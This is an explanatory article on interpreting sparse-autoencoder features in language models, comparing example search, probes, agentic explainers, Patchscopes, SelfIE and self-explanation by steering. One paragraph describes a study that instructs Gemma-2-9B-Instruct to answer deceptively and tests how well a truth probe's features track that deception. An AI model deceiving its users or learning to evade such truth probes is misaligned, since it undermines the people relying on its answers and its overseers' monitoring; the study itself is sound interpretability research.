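# Explaining a model's internal features by intervening on them and letting the model generate

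## Features, and how they are explained from outside the model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. To make each prediction, it computes millions of intermediate numbers that no engineer chose. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what those numbers stand for. Much of the field now works with features, which are directions in the space of a model's internal activity that seem to stand for something, such as a topic, a word or a texture in an image. One way to learn what a feature stands for is to add it to the model's computation and read the text the model then generates. Older methods don't change the computation. Researchers instead search a large body of text for passages that make the feature active, or train a small classifier to detect a property they picked beforehand.

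### What a feature is

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer computes something from the vector there and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the result to the vector at that position. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations.

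A feature is a direction in activation space, or a combination of neurons, that researchers treat as a candidate unit of meaning. They study combinations because single neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are usually hard to interpret. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) note in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that most neurons are polysemantic, which means they become active in contexts that can have little to do with one another.

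The usual tool for finding features in bulk is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Write h for the residual stream vector at one token. Apart from the bookkeeping of constant terms, the standard form, which Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out in *SAGE*, is an encoder followed by a decoder:

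f = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

The encoder multiplies h by a matrix E, adds an offset b, and replaces every negative result with zero (a step called ReLU). Each resulting number fᵢ is the activation of feature i. The decoder multiplies each feature's decoder vector dᵢ by fᵢ, then adds up the results and another offset c to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₙ). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The dictionary has many more features than h has entries. SAEs commonly have tens of thousands of features and sometimes millions, but in those that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 are active at a time.

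This training does not involve meaning, so it produces a numbered list of unnamed directions that someone has to name afterwards. The directions are not parts of the model in the way neurons are. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) stress in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that the directions are learned approximations, so when a description is bad, either the description or the feature may be at fault.

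Given a direction d, changing the model's computation takes one line:

h → h + αd

Steering means adding the vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model runs, so that later layers compute from the altered value. The multiplier α is the steering strength. For an SAE feature, adding αdᵢ is equivalent to raising fᵢ by α in the decoder's sum. Clamping, a close variant, holds the feature's activation at a fixed high value regardless of the text.

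### What the feature responds to, and what it does

If a feature is labeled "war", the label could mean that text about war activates the feature, or that the feature makes the model write about war when active. People often treat these two claims as the same, but one can be true without the other.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that becomes active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model's output drift towards war. Someone who saw only the inputs would call it a business feature, while the outputs alone would suggest a military one. Considered together, they suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

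The inputs that activate a feature are sometimes close to useless for explaining it. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, that makes the model produce words related to reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. They call this an output feature. They argue that a description of the inputs has to approximate everything the model computes to produce the feature's activation. That could be a great deal for a highly capable model on a hard task, even if the feature's effect on the output is simple.

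### Example search

The most common way to name a feature is to look at what activates it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces this practice in language models to 2015 and 2016, when researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. The automatic version dates from May 2023, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 neurons received explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

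SAEs provided better features to explain, and the method now has four standard steps. The details below come from Paulo and colleagues, whose code is public.

1. Run a corpus through the subject model (the model whose features are in question) and record every feature's activation at every token. They used 10 million tokens of web text.
2. For each feature, keep a set of passages that activate it. They kept 40, each 32 tokens long.
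3. Show the passages to an explainer, another language model, with the activating tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description of what the passages share.
4. Give the description to a judge, usually also a language model, and test whether it can use the description to predict the feature's behaviour on other passages.

The explaining step costs about $200 for a million features. In step 2, an explainer given only the strongest activations tends to write a specific description that fails for the weaker ones. Sampling from the whole range gives a description that covers more cases but can be too broad to be informative. Pipelines in 2026 still face this trade-off. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, describes one that sorts documents into bins by activation strength, takes snippets from every bin, and prompts a small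 Gemini model for a description of at most 20 words.

### How a description gets its score

Bills and colleagues introduced the simulation score. The judge reads the description and predicts the feature's activation at each token of some test passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Paulo and colleagues prefer detection, which costs a fifth as much or less. The judge sees whole passages and decides which of them activate the feature. A convenient score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages that the judge accepts and the share of non-activating passages that it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

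A language model writes new passages to fit the feature's description, and the generation score is the share of them that activate the feature.

These measures can give very different results. The research group EleutherAI uses the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". We can test a broad label ("the word 'stop'") and a narrow one ("'stop' after 'don't'") on 100 activating passages and 100 random ones. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Of the activating passages, 60 contain "don't stop" and 40 contain "won't stop", while one random passage contains "stop" in some other context. A writer model then produces ten new passages for each label.

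| | Broad label | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|
| Activating passages accepted | 100 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Random passages rejected | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Detection score | (1.00 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.995 | (0.60 + 1.00) / 2 = 0.80 |
| New passages that activate the feature | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Generation score | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The broad label scores much higher on detection but much lower on generation. In the generation test, a writer given this label produces sentences about bus stops and stop signs, which do not activate the feature. Detection misses this fault because random passages rarely contain the word. If the feature is active in one of every 10,000 passages, about 99 of every 100 passages that fit the broad label do not activate it, yet the detection score is still 0.995.

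Harder negatives would expose this. If the random passages were replaced with 100 that contain "stop" in other settings, the broad label's score would drop to 0.5, while the narrow label's would stay at 0.80. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) uses negative sentences that closely resemble the activating ones, because automatic explanations tend to be too broad. The narrow label is also wrong, because it leaves out "won't", but a perfect generation score does not reveal that error.

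Real labels show the same split. Han and colleagues tested descriptions made in the style of Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. Across three models, the descriptions were right about held-out text 52 to 70% of the time. When used as instructions for writing new text that activates the feature, they succeeded 9 to 75% of the time.

Some of those failures come from the feature rather than its label. Tian and colleagues tested features without using labels. They showed a language model a feature's activating passages, asked for more of the same, and checked whether the feature responded. Of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages. Blinded human raters found 79% of the new passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of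 genuine examples. So a low generation score can mean that the label is accurate but the feature responds inconsistently. That applies to about 6% of the high-scoring features in their sample, too few to account for numbers like 9%.

A label can also score high on detection even if it fits many other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found the label "plural nouns" on 101 of them, spread over two models and 18 layers. Four in five features shared a label with at least one other. The "plural nouns" label may well be true of all 101 features, but it does not distinguish between them, and ordinary detection does not require the judge to do so.

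A program can also earn a good score without reading the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that non-activating passages in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia usually had more marked tokens than activating ones, purely because of how the code placed the marks. A rule that only compares the number of marks scored 0.902 on 500 features of GPT-2, while the language models that had read the descriptions scored 0.844. Chen does not find that published rankings of features are wrong, and the same rule gave no clear result on a small set of features from Gemma. But a score like 0.84 is, on its own, weak evidence that a description is good.

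### Agents that test their own descriptions

Newer systems let the explainer test its explanations, which it can't do if it only sees one batch of passages and writes one sentence. In SAGE, which Han and colleagues built on GPT-5, the explainer starts with the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four competing hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the system writes a test sentence that should activate the feature, runs it through the subject model, and measures the activation. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects, or refines the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries a different test. If several hypotheses remain, the final description lists them all, which suits features that respond to more than one thing.

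Neuronpedia labeled one feature in Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the label to the ending of "can't" alone. Generation scores rose for every model and layer tested, including from 0.12 to 0.67 in a late layer of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

That result comes from only ten features per layer. SAGE would also be expected to do well on generation, because it improves its hypotheses by writing text and checking whether the text activates the feature, which is roughly what the generation score measures. Its gains in predicting activations on held-out text were smaller, and at one layer of Qwen3-4B there was no gain. At that layer the generation score was only 0.23, so most of the text written from SAGE's descriptions still failed to activate the feature.

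*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses a stricter test at each round, with 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French. Overall, a refined description ranked above the original for 64 to 83% of features, depending on which model did the refining. The individual corrections are more persuasive than this win rate, because the original competes against up to four refinements. With four refinements, if all five descriptions were equally good, one of the refinements would rank first 80% of the time.

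### What a search through text cannot show

Even an agent starts from whatever passages its corpus contains. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the choice of corpus can change what a neuron appears to represent. They collected the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they opened with a date and recounted an event. In novels, they described people taking documents and business cards out of pockets and briefcases. Each set would have supported a confident label. Across four datasets, the neurons they annotated showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

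As a control, they repeated the exercise with random directions in BERT's activation space. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 80% for real neurons and 14% for sentences drawn at random. Sentences that lie far out in almost any direction seem to resemble each other, so a coherent set of top examples is poor evidence that the direction is a meaningful unit.

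This probably carries over to SAE features only in part. SAEs are designed to find directions that are easier to interpret than neurons, and Paulo and colleagues report that drawing examples from the SAE's own training data made little difference to the scores. However, a description and test passages from the same corpus share its gaps, which a score would not reveal. A simpler problem is that a feature that never fires in the corpus gets no description. In an SAE with 131,000 features, 15% of the features in a typical layer were never active in the 10 million tokens, though the share fell to 1% with a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

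The other weakness concerns causes. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the best explanations from Bills and colleagues, all of which had scored at least 0.8. They first tested the explanations as claims about inputs. Of the strings that fitted an explanation, 64% activated the neuron, and of the strings that activated the neuron, 50% fitted the explanation. Within this group, explanations with higher original scores did not do better. The reason is the same as in the "stop" example. Each original score was based on five passages with top activations and five random ones, and the random passages almost never included the rare counterexamples.

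Then they tested whether the neurons do what their labels suggest. For example, some neurons might be labeled "years", and the model might correctly continue "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The test would record those neurons' values while the model processes the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, then paste them into the run on 2023. If the neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better.

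Huang and colleagues acknowledge that single neurons may be the wrong unit, and they found no task in which changing one neuron altered the model's behaviour. But neurons that they selected from the same layers by a simple correlation with the relevant tokens had a much larger effect, so the explanations were also identifying the wrong neurons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later found a milder version of the problem in SAE features. Descriptions from example search were best at predicting what activates a feature, but were generally worse than descriptions built from the feature's effects at predicting what the model writes under steering, with gaps of up to 15 to 30% in both directions.

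### Probes

To train a probe, a researcher starts with a concept and looks for a matching direction in the model's activations. The researcher collects text that has some property and text that lacks it, records the activations h for both, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. The simplest kind computes w·h + b and classifies the text as having the property when the result is positive. If the classifier does well on new text, the property can be recovered from the activations, and w is a direction already labeled with that property. Barez and colleagues place the method's heyday between 2016 and 2019, when researchers trained probes for properties such as syntactic category and sentence length.

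A probe's direction comes with a label because the researcher chose the concept it was trained to detect. Probes are therefore useful for testing whether a model represents a given concept, such as the truth of a statement, but awkward for explaining an unlabelled feature. The researcher would have to guess the feature's concept, train a probe for it, and check whether the two directions are similar. This fails if nobody thinks of the right concept, and probably nobody would have thought of "war, but in commercial settings".

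Like example search, probes also fail to show whether the model uses a feature. According to the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021), researchers hoped that simple classifiers such as linear probes would reveal the features that the model itself uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a counterexample. A network takes in three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three internal values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. It outputs a copy of the second value. A probe on the first value recovers i + j perfectly, but deleting that value would not change the output. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a similar result for trained language models, where probes could reliably recover linguistic properties that the models had no way to use in their task.

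Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in a larger model. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and used an existing probe that reads truth from its activations. They listed the SAE features that line up best with the probe's direction, and separately the features to which the model's answer is most sensitive. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. They then removed features by subtracting each one's contribution, fᵢdᵢ, from the residual stream. Removing features from both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The difference shrank when they chose the features on one half of the questions and tested on the other half (12% against 8.5%), so the features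 only on the probe's list do affect some answers, but it took an intervention to find out which features mattered.

Researchers can also activate a feature directly, by adding its vector to the residual stream, and read what the model writes, rather than search for text that activates the feature. The prompt can be ordinary text, in which case the output shows what the feature pushes the model towards (Paulo and colleagues also score descriptions against steered text of this kind). Or the prompt can ask for the meaning of a placeholder word, with the feature's vector in place of the word's own representation, so that the subject model writes the description itself. Neither version needs a corpus that happens to contain the right passages, or a concept that someone thought of in advance, and a difference between the steered and unsteered text is an effect of the vector. However, the model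 is writing with a foreign vector in its computation, so even a fluent sentence may depend as much on the prompt or the strength of the intervention as on the feature.

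## Inserting a feature into a prompt and asking what it means

In early 2024, two groups published methods for replacing a word in a prompt with a vector and asking the model about the vector. Both groups wanted to read the activations that a model computes on ordinary text, rather than SAE features. Both relied on the fact that language models are already good at answering questions about a passage in the prompt.

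### Patchscopes and SelfIE

The more general version comes from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*. It uses two runs. In the source run, a model processes some text, and the researcher copies the vector h at token position i and layer ℓ. In the target run, a model processes a different prompt, and the researcher overwrites the vector at position i′ and layer ℓ′:

h′[i′, ℓ′] ← f(h[i, ℓ])

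The later layers then compute from the new vector, and the model generates its answer. The mapping f can change the vector before it is inserted, but in most of the experiments it leaves the vector unchanged. The two runs usually use the same model, though one can also insert a smaller model's vectors into a larger model.

The target prompt determines the kind of answer the model gives. A prompt made of repetitions ("cat → cat; tree → tree; x") encourages the model to print the word that the vector stands for. "The largest city in x" leads it to state a fact. A list of names with short descriptions, ending in a bare x, leads it to write a description. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this last prompt with vectors for the final token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", taken from successive layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model. With the vector from layer 1, the model described a country in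 the United Kingdom. With the one from layer 5, it described a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales, and it did not describe Diana until layer 6.

The Patchscopes paper also compared its method with probes on 12 tasks, using GPT-J, an older open model. Patchscopes needed no training data and was significantly more accurate on six of the tasks. For example, it recovered a country's currency from the vector for the country 51% of the time, against 18% for the probe. It was significantly less accurate on one task. However, the marking was generous to Patchscopes, because its answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens for at least one choice of target layer, whereas the probe made only one prediction. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples each.

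Even a correct answer doesn't show that all of its information came from the inserted vector, because the layers after the insertion do further computation and may add facts. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the later layers can decode the information from the vector.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used one all-purpose prompt with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. The user's message is a placeholder repeated five times, and the model's reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3, they replaced all five placeholders with the vector they wanted to read. Accuracy was generally higher when they inserted the vector before layer 20. Inserting it later may leave too few layers to carry the information to the end of the prompt.

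To test the method, they gave the model descriptions of events in text-adventure games, took its vector for an object, and asked which of two states the object was in. The answers were right 60 to 80% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A linear probe needed about 100 training examples to do as well. Smaller versions of the model did worse, partly because more of their responses picked neither option (27% for the 7B model, compared with 4% for the 70B model). Among responses that picked an option, the smaller models were about as accurate as the large one.

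Chen and colleagues also noticed that the model tends to keep writing after it has described the vector. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the vector might contain the whole claim, or only "Mount Everest", with the rest being what usually follows. They score each word by how much the vector raises its probability:

relevancy(tᵢ) = P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words, vector) − P(tᵢ | prompt, earlier words)

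Suppose (with invented numbers) that "Mount" has a probability of 0.60 with the vector in place and 0.001 without it. Its relevancy is 0.599. If "attraction", after "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", has a probability of 0.70 with the vector and 0.68 without it, its relevancy is 0.02, so that word is weak evidence of what the vector represents. The score is useful for trimming an explanation, but it can't show that the explanation is right, because a wrong word also scores high if the vector caused it.

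### One run with an SAE feature

In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) applied the technique to features, mostly using Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google.

1. Take the feature's decoder vector d from the SAE and multiply it by a strength α.
2. Give the model the question 'What is the meaning of the word "X"?' and write the start of its answer: 'The meaning of the word "X" is "'.
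3. At layer 2, replace the residual stream vector at each X with αd. (Inserting at layer 0 or in the input embeddings also works.)
4. Let the remaining layers run, and let the model finish the sentence.

The result looks like a dictionary entry. For one feature, a run produced "something that is beautiful, pleasant, or charming, especially". The definition varies with the feature and the strength used. Each explanation requires only a short generation by the model under study, without a second, larger model.

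In the notation of Patchscopes, the feature direction d replaces the source activation h, and f is multiplication by α. A feature specifies only a direction, so without a source run the experimenter has to choose the vector's length. The model may also never have computed a vector like αd on any text, because real activations are sums of many features.

The prompt also influences the output. It presents X as a word with a meaning, and the opening quotation mark makes a definition almost the only natural continuation. The model will write one whether or not the vector contains anything it can use.

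The model can also combine an inserted vector with what it knows. In the comments on *Self-explaining SAE features*, a reader averaged the decoder vectors of a "France" feature and a "capital cities" feature, inserted the result, and got descriptions of Paris. Neither feature is specifically about Paris. The answer is sensible, but some of its content may come from the model's knowledge and not from the vector, which is the same caveat as in Patchscopes.

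### Why the strength decides the result

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that the explanation depends heavily on α. When α was too low, they often got definitions that contradicted one another. When it was too high, the definitions became generic. In one case the model wrote that X was a word or phrase "used to refer to something specific". The prompt already implies this about X, and the model could write it about almost any feature.

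They suggest that a weak vector is simply hard for the model to detect. The architecture offers a more detailed explanation, though nobody has shown that it is the whole story. Models like Gemma rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer reads it, so the first layer after the insertion computes the same thing at X whether α is 2 or 200. The difference appears when the layer adds its result to αd. Suppose d has length 1, and the later layers add vectors that come to a total length of 20 at right angles to d. The cosine between the sum and d, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular, is then

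α / √(α² + 400)

This is 0.10 for α = 2, 0.71 for α = 20 and 0.995 for α = 200. At α = 2, the layers' additions nearly hide the feature. At α = 200, the additions make almost no difference, although they normally turn a raw word vector into something the model can use in a sentence. Good explanations would have to come from an α between these extremes, and the right value depends on the feature and on the size of the model's other activations.

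Definitions also varied with length in an earlier experiment that did not involve features. *Mapping the semantic void* reports asking GPT-J to define made-up vectors in its word-embedding space. The definitions depended on the vector's distance from the average embedding, and the same few seemingly arbitrary topics recurred at various distances, including holes and small, flat, yellowish-white things. If a model produces definitions like these for vectors that stand for no word, a specific and fluent definition is weak evidence that a vector means anything.

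*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a Llama 3 feature whose description changed with the strength at which it was inserted. At strength 1, the description was "a small hill or mound of earth". At strength 2, it was a device or system that detects and reports an event, like an alarm. At strength 3, it was "a formal meeting or gathering, especially one for a special purpose". When the model wrote text to fit each description, the feature was active on 0%, 17% and 3% of the text, respectively. The feature seems to respond to event handlers, pieces of code that run when something happens (text written from descriptions like that activated it 98 to 100% of the time). So only the second description was partly right, but a reader couldn't tell that from the wording alone. Pepper and colleagues chose this example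 because it is striking, and the descriptions of other features are less erratic.

Inserting some features at high strength prevents the model from explaining them. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024) reports that the model refuses to explain a refusal feature inserted at a large strength. The inserted vector is then steering the model, which is informative, but a reader who expects a definition could easily count the refusal as a failure.

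### Choosing a strength automatically

One solution is to generate explanations at many strengths and read them all. This is slow, and it lets the reader choose whichever one sounds best. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore tried three measures for picking the strength automatically.

Self-similarity compares the feature with the model's state just before it answers:

self-similarity(α) = cos(h₁₆(α), d)

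Here h₁₆(α) is the residual stream vector at layer 16 (of 18) at the last token of the prompt. If the model has picked up the feature, the feature's direction should be visible there. The method usually can't explain a feature whose self-similarity stays low at every strength. But self-similarity is a poor way to choose between strengths, because it keeps rising after the explanations have become generic.

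Self-similarity can also be misleading about whole features. One feature, for references from "the first" to "the second", had low self-similarity although the model's explanations captured part of its meaning. Another, for "Sara" and "trace", had high self-similarity, but the explanations were wrong. Typical values also differ between layers, so each layer needs its own threshold. As a rule of thumb, Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest counting anything above about 0.01 as a success. But two random directions in a space with 2,048 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2B, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a single value near the threshold is weak evidence of success.

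The second measure is the entropy of the first word of the answer, or more exactly its first token:

entropy(α) = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

The sum runs over every token t that could come first, and p(t) is the model's probability for it. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when many tokens are about equally likely. It tends to rise at high strengths, where the answers become generic, and it often dips between strengths 30 and 50, at the strength that gives the best explanation. But this dip is usually not the lowest point on the curve, which tends to come at a lower strength, and sometimes at zero, where the prompt contains no information about the feature. Kharlapenko and colleagues give an argument from information theory for why low entropy should go with good explanations, but they add that their preliminary experiments gave it little support.

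The third measure combines the other two, after rescaling them to similar ranges:

composite(α) = w · self-similarity(α) − (1 − w) · entropy(α)

The weight w, which was only lightly tuned, sets the balance between self-similarity and entropy. Self-similarity penalizes very low strengths and entropy penalizes very high ones, so the composite includes the best strength among its top three choices much more often than either measure does alone. It still goes wrong when self-similarity has a random spike or drifts upward, or when entropy peaks early. All three measures also share a more basic limitation: they reflect whether the model has registered the vector and how certain it is, but the "Sara" and "trace" feature shows that a model can register a vector and still misdescribe it.

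A reader of the post asked whether the best strength is the one that makes the vector as long as the neighbouring vectors in the prompt. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) later set the length in roughly this way in *SAEVerbalizer*, but for a model they had trained to describe features. Pepper and colleagues learn a correction to the vector from labelled examples.

### How the explanations compare with example search

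Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the method on half of the 16,384 features in an SAE on layer 6 of Gemma 2B. For each feature they generated 32 explanations, at strengths from 0 to 200, and dropped the features whose self-similarity never got high enough. Llama 70B, a much larger model, then judged whether the explanations agreed with the feature's label on Neuronpedia. They agreed for about 51% of features using all 32 explanations, and for about 54% using only the three that the composite ranked highest.

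It is a little odd that three explanations did better than the 32 that include them, since a judge looking for any match should find at least as many in the longer list. Presumably the bad explanations made the judge miss some matches, in which case the 51% would partly measure how well Llama 70B can pick out a good explanation among bad ones.

Agreement does not show which method is right when they differ, so the authors drew 100 features at random from the disagreements in the 32-explanation test and marked each pair by hand, once leniently and once strictly. An explanation was correct under lenient marking if it conveyed the meaning of the concept, but strict marking required it to identify the concept more exactly.

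| Verdict on 100 disagreements | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Only self-explanation correct | 33 | 20 |
| Only example search correct | 9 | 21 |
| Both correct | 30 | 29 |
| Both correct, but the right self-explanation was not in the top three | 5 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 |
| Feature too hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Self-explanation scores clearly higher than example search under lenient marking, but under strict marking the two are level only if someone looks through all 32 explanations. With just the composite's top three, self-explanation is correct for 49 features under strict marking and example search for 60.

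The sample contains only disagreements, so these figures are not accuracy rates for either method. Matching explanations are right or wrong together, and the judge found matches for about half the features. The gap between the methods over all features is therefore about half as large as in the sample, which reduces the lenient lead from 24 in 100 to about 12. The table also shows that the judge was unreliable, since the authors thought both explanations were correct in 35 of the 100 supposed disagreements (39 under strict marking). If that proportion holds for the other disagreements, and if the judge was right about the agreements, the two methods agreed on close to 70% of features.

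The authors reached the verdicts themselves. A reader asked how they had established the truth about each feature, worried that a feature can seem to respond to a certain word but actually respond to it only some of the time. The authors answered that they had looked at examples from different levels of activation and used their judgement, which they called a "potentially very inaccurate" stand-in. They had an automatic scoring pipeline but found it too slow to run on so many explanations.

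The Neuronpedia labels were also a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 wrote them after seeing only a few top examples for each feature. Neuronpedia still displays GPT-3.5's labels for this SAE, such as "instructions or steps for a specific task". Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline was weak, and say they are not confident that anyone should prefer their method to example search.

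Pepper and colleagues ran a harder test on larger models. They generated six self-explanations per feature, each at a different strength, then kept the one that scored best and scored it again from scratch. They compared it with the existing label from example search, either alone or with five paraphrases to match the six attempts. Detection F1 is high when a judge given the description accepts most of the activating passages and few others.

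| | Self-explanation | Search label | Search label plus paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope SAEs) | 30% | 37% | 41% |
| Generation, Llama 3.1 8B (Goodfire SAE) | 36% | 51% | 56% |
| Generation, Llama 3.3 70B (Goodfire SAE) | 48% | 50% | 60% |
| Detection F1, Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope SAEs) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Detection F1, Llama 3.3 70B (Goodfire SAE) | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

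Self-explanation loses every comparison, even though its attempt is chosen by score, an advantage that the composite measure doesn't provide. These comparisons are better evidence than the hand-read sample because they cover many more features and don't rely on the authors' opinions. They suggest that the untrained method did well on Gemma 2B partly because the labels were poor and the marking was lenient.

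The method may still be worth running alongside example search, because the two make different mistakes. For the event-handler feature, example search gave the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet". That label was shared by 51 features and scored 2%. The self-explanation about alarms was vague, but it suggested the right idea and scored 17%.

### Getting the meaning but not the word

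The gap between lenient and strict marking comes largely from features like 11866 in the Gemma SAE, which is most active on the word "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. Example search labels this feature "compile", whereas self-explanation describes the word's broader meaning without giving the word itself.

The prompt asks for a dictionary-style definition, which leaves out the word being defined. This makes the definition a poor guide to the feature. Someone who read only a definition of "compile" would expect the feature to respond just as strongly to "gather" or "assemble", and text written from the definition might never include "compile", the word that matters most.

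Feature 14054 is worse because it has no meaning to define. It is active on words that start with "Char". The explanations at different strengths included "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", and the definition about beautiful and charming things quoted earlier. The model seems to define some word that begins with "char". Each definition makes sense once you know the spelling pattern, but nobody could infer the pattern from the definitions. With example search, the pattern is easy to spot because you can see the shared letters in a list of passages.

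Kharlapenko and colleagues responded with a second prompt. It tells the model to repeat "X" four times exactly as written, supplies the first three copies in the answer, and leaves the model to write the fourth, with the feature inserted at every X. This resembles the repetition prompt from Patchscopes and avoids requesting a meaning. It worked to some extent for the "Char" feature. Its failures are also easier to recognise, because the model usually prints a blank or the word "repeat", probably copied from the instruction. It doesn't help with features that have low self-similarity, though, because the curves for the two prompts are often alike. Repeating the placeholder several times, as Chen and colleagues did in SelfIE, didn't help much with either prompt.

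The placeholder may be part of the problem. The model has already processed the letter X by layer 2, and later tokens can pick up traces of it from the earlier layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspected this contamination when their descriptions got worse with later insertion. A reader of the Gemma post noticed that explanations at high strengths drifted towards letters and characters, and replaced X with a special token that stands for unreadable text. After the reader also shortened the prompt, the model printed "char" about 80% of the time, by the reader's estimate, but many of the accompanying definitions were still wrong. Pepper and colleagues insert the vector at the embedding layer, before any other layer has run, so the placeholder leaves no trace.

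The same reader then added 5 to 10 passages that activate the feature, with the activating word blanked out and the feature's vector in each blank. The model now named "compile" at every strength from 10 to 100. However, a language model could often fill in such blanks from the passages alone, and the "Char" feature suggests that the model drew much of its answer from them. The model printed "Char" but said the word referred to the Catholic Church or to a religious movement, which was the subject of some of the passages.

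## Amplifying a feature in ordinary text and describing what changes

Researchers can avoid the influence of a question about "X" by giving the model ordinary text to continue, such as "I think", and amplifying the feature while the model runs. They compare the result with what the model does without amplification, and an explainer, usually a separate model, describes the difference.

### TokenChange and VocabProj

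Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two methods that use little compute to find out what a feature promotes. Both work with logits, the scores that a model computes for every token in its vocabulary and then converts into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds of coming next by about 2.7.

TokenChange measures how the logits move when the feature is high:

1. Take 32 random passages of 32 tokens each from the Pile, a public collection of text.
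2. Run the subject model on them and record the logits at every position.
3. Clamp the feature to a high value and run the model again.
4. For each token in the vocabulary, average the change in its logit over all passages and positions.
5. Give the explainer (GPT-4o mini) the 20 tokens that rose most and the 20 that fell most, and ask for a description.

VocabProj does not run the model at all. The last thing a language model does is rescale the residual stream vector and multiply it by a matrix W, which has one row per token. VocabProj applies this step directly to the feature's vector d:

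logits = W · LayerNorm(d)

LayerNorm does the rescaling. The explainer gets the top and bottom 50 tokens. Interpretability researchers call this way of reading a vector the logit lens.

Of the two methods, only TokenChange intervenes on the model. VocabProj shows which tokens the feature would promote if its vector reached the end of the model unchanged, which is nearly true in the last layer. But a feature in layer 3 of 26 passes through 23 more layers, which can strengthen, cancel, or change its effect. As expected, VocabProj's descriptions predict steered text worst for features in early layers and improve with depth. For many features, though, the two methods give similar descriptions.

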